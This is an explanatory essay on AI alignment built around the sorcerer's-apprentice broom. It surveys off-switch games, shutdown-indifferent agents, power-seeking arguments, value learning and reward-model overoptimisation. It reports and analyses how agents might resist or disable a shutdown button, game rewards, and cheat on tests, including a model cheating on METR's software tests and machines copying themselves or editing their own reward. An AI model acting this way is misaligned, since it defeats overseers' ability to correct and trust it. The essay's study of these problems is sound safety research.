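All these attempts treat the broom's goal as certain and the button as only an obstacle to it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The person's decision to press the switch then gives the robot useful information about what is best for them.

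The robot is considering an action, such as taking the short cut through the library. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only when it is good.

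| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since the person will do that if necessary.

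People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, only while e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the person's choice is as random as a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1. The switch then gives the robot no information about whether it should act, so the robot does better to avoid the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

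A constant error rate is a crude assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot then has more reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

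A robot made to exaggerate its uncertainty so that it always defers makes worse use of its information. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### An agent that has learned enough

The robot's uncertainty may not last. Suppose it studies the apprentice and becomes more confident that he would approve of the action.

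| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot gains by deferring only if the person is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. Once the robot is certain of its guess, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error makes deferring a loss. An Arbital entry cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

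Ignoring the switch does no harm if the robot is right about what the apprentice wants. But the robot may be confident and wrong, for example because its designer left the apprentice's real preferences out of the possibilities it considers. It would then ignore the switch when the apprentice most needs it to work.

The robot may also have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their game, the person's decision is its only source of information. If the robot could find out for itself whether the action was good, it could disable the switch, investigate, and act only if it was. That would be worth 6, whereas deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The game shows that uncertainty can give a robot a reason to accept being switched off, but that reason may not last as the robot learns.

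### No preference between short days and long ones

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that under some innocent-looking conditions, an agent will try to control the button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is pressed to what it expects if it isn't, or the reverse. An agent with years of work left has more to lose from a shutdown than one that will finish soon, and he adds in the abstract that more patient agents will give up more to control the button.

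His solution is an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one. Suppose the broom prefers six buckets by noon to five by noon, and ten by 1 pm to nine by 1 pm, but has no preference between any day that ends at noon and any day that ends at 1 pm. This differs from indifference, because a broom that was indifferent between six buckets by noon and ten by 1 pm would prefer eleven by 1 pm to six by noon, and would again have a reason to care about the button. With no preference between the two kinds of day, adding a bucket to one doesn't make the broom prefer it to the other. The broom therefore violates the first condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, that an agent can compare any two gambles, and no single utility function describes it.

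Guarding the button then looks like wasted effort. If it takes as long as carrying one bucket, the broom delivers five buckets instead of six on a short day, and nine instead of ten on a long one. An agent that compares only days of the same length does worse in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. For the same reason, it will not take time away from carrying buckets to repair the wire. Thornley's definition does not require the agent to make that repair, but Soares's third condition does, so somebody else would have to maintain the button.

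*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train such agents. In small grid worlds, the agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. They learned to choose the short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100. The trained agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, even though it plays both games perfectly. The gap grows with the number of coins in the long game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so the apprentice would lose little if he set the broom's hours himself. The loss is more serious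 for a robot that has to recharge its own battery to finish a long job.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an order to shut down take absolute priority over every other task. This priority applies only once the order is given, so the broom can work normally until then. But absolute priority has the same drawback as in Asimov's First Law. If no amount of useful work can outweigh a small chance of disobeying, the broom may stop at any noise that could have been an order to stop.

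### Shutdown as the main goal

Yudkowsky treated a broom whose goal is to be switched off as a failure. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests deliberately giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down, and a secondary goal of doing useful work if it cannot achieve that.

The simplest version is safe but nearly useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that Jarryd Martin and colleagues devised in 2016, whose rewards are all negative except for a reward of 0 once it has shut down. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, so a broom with these rewards would stop before picking up a bucket.

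Conitzer would therefore put the button behind a barrier that only a worryingly capable system could get past. A broom that cannot reach the button carries water as usual, while one clever enough to be dangerous reaches it and switches itself off. People would not have to recognise the danger and then give up a profitable machine, as they would with an ordinary off switch. The design deliberately breaks Soares's second condition, since the system has an incentive to press the button.

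He gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never build a dangerous system. It assumes that:

- every dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to reach the button;
- developers will test a system with roughly those lesser abilities before they build a dangerous one;
- that system will immediately press the button; and
- the developers will then stop building more capable systems.

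The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, but these are strong, as Conitzer admits. The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, which is as hard as listing everything the broom might damage. The last assumption may be the least realistic, because an owner whose broom keeps switching itself off will be tempted to build a stronger barrier.

The method also has drawbacks when it works. The system may waste effort looking for a way to the button, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it worthwhile for the system to give up after a short time. People might depend on the system for years before it succeeded in shutting itself down. It might also shut down in a harmful way, for example by first creating other systems to make sure that it stays off. Conitzer wants it to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, but this requires a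 good way to measure side effects. He offers the method as an addition to other precautions, which seems the right role for it.

### How general is the reason to avoid shutdown?

A broom that scores points only for a full cauldron has a reason to avoid being shut down. Some researchers have tried to prove that agents would have such a reason under most goals. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting reward functions. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of ten states, each with a different reward, and one of those states is shutdown. Across all possible arrangements of the ten rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in only one tenth, so in this sense most reward functions favour staying on.

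Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that the result depends on describing shutdown as a single state. Suppose designers replaced that state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. By the same method, most reward functions would now favour counting sheep. If real agents would behave that way, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they would not, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

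The count also leaves out the designer's influence on the agent's values. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad notes that an agent pursues its own values, not every rearrangement of them. Predicting behaviour from the count would require showing that ordinary design and training could easily have produced the rearranged values. Similarly, most possible ways of treating an old lady who needs help crossing the road are bad, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to treat her badly.

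Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Training tests an agent's rewards only in the situations the agent meets during training. For a new situation, one can take any reward function that favours shutdown and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, but a patient agent that follows it will avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the functions that fit the training favour shutdown.

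This makes shutdown avoidance likely only if training is equally likely to produce each of these functions, and Thorstad argues that it is not. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. He is right that systems apply what they learn to new cases, but they can apply it wrongly, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

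Thorstad also argues that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat whatever it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may likewise prefer to continue until somebody asks it to stop, and may take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. This is a good objection to the claim that any capable agent will resist shutdown, and tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) can check whether particular agents halt on request. But it gives the apprentice no reason to trust a broom that scores only the water level, because his wishes don't affect its score. If he builds a broom that cares about his wishes, its willingness to stop will still depend on how sure it is of those wishes and how often it thinks he is mistaken.

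## Learning the objective from people

A broom can serve the apprentice's wishes only if it can find out what they are. He left the sorcerer's books out of his scoring line, but anyone who watched the household for a week would notice that people keep water away from the books. In value learning, the machine infers the objective from people's behaviour or judgements, so the designer does not have to write all of it. Soares expects that builders of advanced systems will need value learning, because human values are complicated and depend on context.

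### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three methods for doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The general procedure is:

1. The engineer describes the situations a person can be in, the available actions, and what each action leads to.
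2. The engineer records what the person does.
3. A program searches for a reward function under which that behaviour scores at least as well as any alternative.
4. The machine uses this reward function to plan its own actions.

A machine that only copied people would skip the last two steps, but it could not do better than those people or adapt to a new workshop.

Suppose an experienced servant carries water through the courtyard, which takes 10 minutes, rather than through the library, which takes 6 minutes but has an even chance of soaking the books. Let the reward fall by 1 for each minute and by k for soaked books, where k is unknown. The courtyard scores −10 and the library scores −6 − 0.5k, so the servant's choice implies that k is at least 8. One icy morning the courtyard would take 30 minutes, and the servant goes through the library, which implies that k is at most 48. The program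 now has a rough value for the books that nobody had to write down, although the engineer did have to include soaked books among the things that could affect the reward.

People are not perfectly consistent, so most methods allow for mistakes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the most popular of these methods at the time. For a single choice, it assumes that a person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × score), where a higher β means the person more reliably picks high-scoring actions.

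Suppose the servant takes the courtyard on nine ordinary mornings out of ten. If the engineer sets β to 1, he infers that k is about 12, but setting β to 0.1 gives about 52. He could determine both numbers by watching mornings with many different delays, but only because he has already assumed that the servant errs at random and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the servant avoids the library because he thinks it is haunted, the program will overvalue the books however long it watches.

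### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

A reward function that gives every outcome the same score fits any behaviour, since no action is better than another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Before the icy morning, this rule would have set k to the highest value the engineer allowed, but that value would have been just a guess.

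Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. Watching people in more situations can remove some of the rest, as it did on the icy morning. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of watching can remove. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner turns a person's goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

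Suppose the machine can already predict what the servant will do in every possible situation. All these explanations still fit:

| What the servant wants | How the servant chooses |
|---|---|
| Water in the cauldron and dry books | Sensibly, with some ordinary mistakes |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores his goals |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what he does | By taking whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
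| An empty cauldron and soaked books | By the sensible method turned upside down, so that he always works against his own goals |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any reward function, some planner makes it fit the observed behaviour. They also used an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a machine does when it cannot rule out any reward function, there is one under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

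Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. The second and third explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are close to the shortest possible. The fourth is about as short as the first, because a program can produce it by adding two minus signs to the first. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

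They also conjecture that the first explanation is longer than the second and third, because a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about that person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked about gambles like the ones Allais devised, participants differed on which choices were rational, and some later changed their minds. A machine that observed someone choosing the certain $1 million could not determine from the choice alone whether it reflected a preference or an error.

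People regularly infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they reason, and that a designer has to give a machine some of these too. Even the simple assumption that people seldom work against their own goals would eliminate the last row of the table. Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful, but the result means that more data cannot replace the designer's account of how people think.

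### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those. The robot later comes to lava, which the reward function does not cover, and drives into it.

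Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer whose true reward is w* writes the reward w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training).

The robot uses this formula in reverse to work out which true rewards are likely, given what Alice wrote. There was no lava in training, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as hers. The robot therefore cannot conclude that lava is harmless just because she left it out of her reward.

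The robot also needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, a 6-step shortcut crosses two squares of lava, and a 10-step detour avoids them. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| Route | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −6 | −26 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average score still drives into the lava, because the three possible values average zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot choose the route with the best worst-case score. Its caution therefore came from both its uncertainty and the planning rule they wrote.

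In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could label lava as the target, and the cautious robot did worse because its inference became harder. It had to find a simple formula on the 50 numbers that matched behaviour based on the sorted labels, and work out how uncertain that formula was. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some new squares, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed.

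The method has limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so the researchers suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. The robot must also consider the true reward, or something close to it, as a possibility, and it must know which situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the apprentice was thinking only of the courtyard when he wrote his scoring line, and so left out books. If the broom wrongly believes that he also considered the library, it will conclude that he does not mind if the books get wet.

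### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world, and the machine keeps learning as they go, whereas Alice's robot learns from one written reward and then acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the game. Both players receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on the person's objective, θ, which only the person knows, though both know the prior probability of each possible objective. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, so nobody has to write either as a separate goal.

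*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine learns from a person's action depends on what the person would have done with a different objective. Suppose the broom starts with a probability of 0.5 that the apprentice minds soaked books. If he would shut the library door 80% of the time when he minds and 20% of the time when he doesn't, a shut door raises that probability to 0.8.

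The two could do better by treating the door as a signal. If he shuts it whenever he minds and only then, a shut door raises the probability that he minds to 1. This is quicker, but if he minds about the books and forgets to shut the door, the broom will be certain that he doesn't mind.

According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early assistance games typically had about ten or fewer possible objectives and took place in small grids, with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10^400 possible objectives. The researchers couldn't list them all, but they still had to define the set.

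People's wishes can also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the objective change between rounds and gives efficient algorithms whose results approach a set fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. The algorithms prescribe policies for both the person and the machine, so the guarantee may not hold if the person behaves differently.

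When a machine serves several people, somebody has to decide how to combine their wishes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches people choose between options and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Suppose the robot can either heat the water early, which is worth 2 to the cook, or keep the books dry, which is worth 3 to the sorcerer. It should protect the books, but the cook can get her way by acting as if hot water were worth 5 to her. To keep up the pretence, she may have to pass up things she wants, and the paper examines how far this discourages people from misleading the robot.

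### Learning from comparisons

Many people who could not write an excellent answer to a question can still say which of two answers is better. Developers of language models use such judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model, usually another neural network, to predict their choices. The usual formula is

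P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap between the scores should be 1. If they prefer B to C 88% of the time, that gap should be 2. The reward model then predicts that they would prefer A to C 95% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. It can also score answers that nobody has seen.

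This formula assumes that people's mistakes are random, as the engineer assumed the servant's were. If people consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, that assumption is false, and the reward model will learn to give confidence a high score.

The developers then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the original model).

The distance is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. A smaller λ lets the developers optimise harder. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

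Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that this training never lowers average quality if the reward equals true quality. He then gives an example with a faulty reward, in which the model can produce three answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that people happened to favour in their comparisons.

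| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sound before training. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and across everything the model produces it is positively correlated with acceptability. Its only serious mistake is about an answer that the model gives once in 50 times. Putting Gans's numbers into the formula gives these averages:

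| λ | Probability of the third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Training initially improves the model by replacing the second answer with the first, then makes it worse by replacing the first with the third. Below a λ of about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the original, even though its average reward has risen throughout. Researchers call this overoptimisation of the reward model. Gans chose the numbers to show that it can happen, so they don't show how often it does.

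He suggests keeping λ fairly large when the reward may be wrong. Where possible, he would also leave the original model unchanged and apply preferences afterwards by generating several answers and choosing among them. This makes it easier to suit users who want different things, because a model trained hard on one mixture of helpfulness and caution has lost many of the answers that suit another.

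But choosing afterwards does not correct a faulty reward. If the developers generate four answers and keep the one with the highest reward, average acceptability rises to 0.84. If they generate 100, it falls to about 0.47, because the third answer will be among them 87% of the time.

### What the designer still writes

Each method replaces a list of everything people value with other decisions, which the designer makes by hand.

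| Method | Model of the person | Possible objectives | Whose judgements count | When learning ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | How reliably people choose, and what mistakes they make | The features that can affect the reward | The people whom the engineer records | When the engineer stops recording and fixes the reward |
| Inverse reward design | How well designers write rewards, and which situations they had in mind | The rewards that the robot considers | Whoever wrote the reward | After one written reward, unless the robot can ask questions |
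| Assistance games | What the person would do under each objective | The set of values for θ, and the prior | The person in the game, or several people and a rule for combining their wishes | No fixed point, but new evidence has little effect once the machine is nearly certain |
| Human comparisons | How the gap in quality affects people's choices | Whatever the reward model can represent | The people who compare answers, and whoever instructs them | When the developers stop collecting comparisons |

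The designer also decides how hard the machine optimises what it has learned, by setting λ in the last method and by using the worst-case rule in inverse reward design.

### Russell's case and the reply

Russell helped to develop the first three of these methods. The argument for them is that designers make mistakes, so a machine should not treat the objective they write as final. If the objective is fixed, a mistake in it remains, and a more capable machine exploits it more thoroughly. If the machine is uncertain about the objective, later evidence can correct the mistake, and until then the machine can act cautiously or ask for help. Soares partly agrees, saying that the better a system is at learning values, the less precisely people have to state them. Learning the objective also saves labour, because a designer can reuse an account of how people make mistakes in many tasks, whereas a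 list of things a broom might damage is of little use for a self-driving car.

Critics reply that this only moves the specification problem. A designer who cannot list what people value must now describe how people act on their values, which may be just as complicated. That description is also harder to test. People can test a written objective by looking at what it makes a machine do, but a wrong model of a person may predict that person's behaviour perfectly, as the explanations of the servant show. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine with a wrong model can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

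MIRI has also criticised the approach of Russell's group by raising the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that tries to optimise human preferences and decides to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour.

For a machine like the broom, Russell's argument is stronger than his critics'. The apprentice forgot the books, but people protect them every day, and even a crude model of the servant would learn this. The critics' reply is stronger where people have never faced the situation or cannot judge the result. It also matters more when a machine searches hard enough to find rare cases. In Gans's example, people who compared 100 pairs of the original model's answers would have seen the third answer only about four times. After heavy training, they would see it constantly.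 New comparisons could then correct the reward if people could tell the answer was bad and the developers were still asking them to compare answers.

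## Stating the objective in ordinary language

The apprentice could also tell the broom what he wants in ordinary language. A language model told to "fill the cauldron by 1 pm" will not usually propose flooding the workshop, and it may well ask what to do about the open books. If a machine can take an order the way a kitchen assistant does, it is not obvious that anyone still has to write a utility function.

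### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made a problem that MIRI's researchers used to call hard look much easier. He distinguished three abilities that people often confuse:

- understanding what people value;
- telling people, for any outcome they describe, how good or bad it is; and
- acting to bring about the outcomes that people value.

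Barnett argued that designers would soon be able to judge outcomes with a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out that year. The model would serve as the explicit value function that had once seemed so hard to write. When people asked GPT-4 moral questions, it answered, and its answers were usually reasonable. This mattered because a system might understand people perfectly and still lie to them or stay silent, so its understanding alone gives a designer nothing to use. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected an advanced AI to lack understanding, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

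Suppose the apprentice replaces his line about 90% and 1 pm with code that describes each possible outcome to a language model and uses the model's rating as the utility.

| Outcome at 1 pm | Model's rating |
|---|---|
| Cauldron full, books dry | 0.95 |
| Cauldron not full, books dry | 0.40 |
| Cauldron full, books soaked | 0.10 |
| Cauldron not full, books soaked | 0.05 |

With the same chances as before, the courtyard route has an expected utility of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, and the library route has about 0.51. The broom therefore takes the courtyard route, although the apprentice never mentioned the books.

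Barnett thought a value function only had to be about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay about the mother in the burning building concerns the judgements "you would make", which are already in the wisher's head. He also cited Soares's talk about the broom, where the first difficulty is that the objective leaves out things Mickey cares about. He took these as evidence that MIRI had once expected two hard problems, writing the function and making a machine maximise it, and he thought the first now looked easier. He argued that the complexity of human values shows only that a machine has to learn them, because nobody can write them all by hand.

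He suggested that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became generally intelligent, too late for the skill to help. Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language models to be so good so early.

Barnett also predicted that near-future AI systems would not "fail dramatically" at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks.

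### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting a goal into the machine's preferences, not its picture of the world. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because it makes this transfer harder and more dangerous. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings, which might be part of a perpetual motion machine but are no reason to expect that anyone can build one.

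Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting machines to misunderstand people. Another participant then restated the dispute in a form that Barnett accepted: if human values are complicated, a machine is unlikely to acquire them by chance, but a designer can now point to them with a very short piece of code that asks GPT what is good.

One critic objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. The comparison is partly unfair, because a stranger knows little about the situation and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model built into the machine could have the same information as the rest of it. But the critic was right that a good adviser does not make a machine take the advice. Bensinger made the same point when he asked how, concretely, good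 language skills would help people to control a much more capable system.

A more technical objection was that a machine's better knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose that training tends to find simple goals, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance of finding it. At first, the intended goal takes 1,010 bits and a bad substitute takes 1,000, so training is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times more likely to find the substitute. After the machine has learned a great deal about people, the goals take only 30 and 20 bits, but the substitute is still about 1,000 times more likely because the difference is still 10 bits. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example shows only that a shorter description of human values is not enough to make training more likely to produce them.

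Soares doubted that sensible answers to moral questions were the right kind of value function. Designers need concepts that remain good when a powerful machine optimises them hard, and he did not think a person's approval or disapproval of particular cases gave enough information to identify them. He added that careful people could do something less demanding and point to these concepts indirectly, for example by telling a machine to do what people would want after long reflection. He also considered choosing something worth optimising to be less than a fifth of the whole problem.

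This objection becomes serious for the broom if the program searches widely. Among millions of possible plans, it might find one whose description earns a rating of 0.99 by mistake, because the plan leaves the workshop looking tidy and hides the damage, a weakness that reward models share.

### What would count as evidence

Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides accept that capable models understand ordinary human wishes, and that understanding does not guarantee good behaviour. When Barnett said that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at identifying what was worth pursuing, Soares said that he did not dispute this. He denied that ordinary people could identify this directly, in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimiser.

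Barnett wanted a forecast that could prove him wrong, so he asked MIRI to name a kind of moral judgement that people could make but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next models to propose pointing indirectly to what people would want. But he admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability in question. It would also be an odd test of whether a model can follow an order.

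Other participants argued about whether anyone can tell what a model prefers. One asked how the critics knew that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without sharing them, since they had no way to inspect its motives. Another thought that language models already cared about people's wishes in some sense, and that the difficulty was making this concern hold up in new situations, under much harder optimisation, and against competing aims. This participant would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

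That seems a better test than moral questions, because it concerns what a model does. The record is mixed. Language models usually handle everyday requests sensibly, as Barnett predicted, but GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tests, whose rules count using forbidden methods as cheating. A model able to do that work could very likely have explained what the testers wanted.

### Byrnes on imitation and rewards

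Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that present language models are mostly well behaved, but expects literal-minded agents like the broom to return. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes the models' good behaviour to pretraining, the stage in which they learn to imitate text by predicting it. If people who write about carrying water usually keep it away from books, a model that imitates them will tend to do so too.

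He illustrates the importance of pretraining with rough, partly made-up chances that a model will produce a correct answer to a hard mathematical problem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training with automatic checks | 30% |

Going from the first figure to the last takes about 164 doublings, and pretraining accounts for 156 of them. On this view, the later stages mainly select among habits the model picked up from human text. Byrnes guessed the numbers, so they illustrate his claim but are not evidence for it.

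Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a brain, and to get its abilities and goals from reinforcement learning. Such a system would learn facts from watching people, but not goals. He gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless he already wants some. Similarly, a broom of this kind could watch the cook walk round the library every day and learn that she protects the books, without coming to want to protect them itself.

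The machine's goals would come from its reward function, which programmers write in a language such as Python. It would learn to pursue what the code rewards, or something related to it, regardless of what the programmers meant. This is the apprentice's original problem, and Byrnes thinks researchers dismissed it too quickly once chatbots turned out to have common sense.

A reward function does not have to be literal, since developers already train reward models on people's judgements and could use one for a brain-like system too. Byrnes argues that reward models work in language models because developers optimise against them only gently, to choose among behaviours that are already there. A brain-like system would have to learn everything it does from its reward. That takes much stronger optimisation, which finds behaviours that the reward model wrongly rewards. A reward that depends on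 what people notice also cannot distinguish between doing nothing bad and not getting caught.

Byrnes also considers the objection that language models become useless but harmless when developers optimise a reward model too hard. For example, they may repeat one word over and over. He replies that language models get their abilities from pretraining, and too much reinforcement learning damages those abilities. A system that got its abilities from reinforcement learning would become more competent with more of it, and might pursue a strange goal competently.

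The main weakness of this argument is that nobody has built the kind of system it describes, so it cannot be tested directly. If useful AI continues to start from human text, the broom problem may never recur in its original form. People can also correct a reward model as they find its mistakes, though Byrnes notes that a correction comes too late for some actions, such as a machine copying itself elsewhere or editing its own reward function.

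A milder version of Byrnes's argument already applies to language models. Developers now do much more training with automatic checks, which reward a model for passing whatever test they have written. Byrnes warns that this training selects for success by any means and could gradually outweigh the influence of human text. His evidence at the time was partly theoretical and partly reports from heavy users that newer models lied and cheated more. Sol's results are consistent with his warning, although METR did not examine how OpenAI trained it.

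He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he expects programmers to choose a machine's basic drives directly, whereas evolution could shape human wishes only through genes. He guesses that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. If so, a short reward function could do a lot of good, but nobody knows what it should contain.

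### Published descriptions of good behaviour

Some developers now publish long documents in ordinary language about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the sources of a model's instructions so that a user cannot override the company's most basic rules, but the model still has to work out what an unclear request means. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains what the company wants and why, and leaves the model to weigh these considerations in each case.

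Rules are easier to check than judgement, but they can stop an agent from doing something necessary. If a broom is told "Never enter the library", wet marks on the floor will show that it disobeyed, but a broom that always obeys won't go in to put out a fire. "Look after the household's things" covers putting out the fire, but people may disagree about whether the broom has complied.

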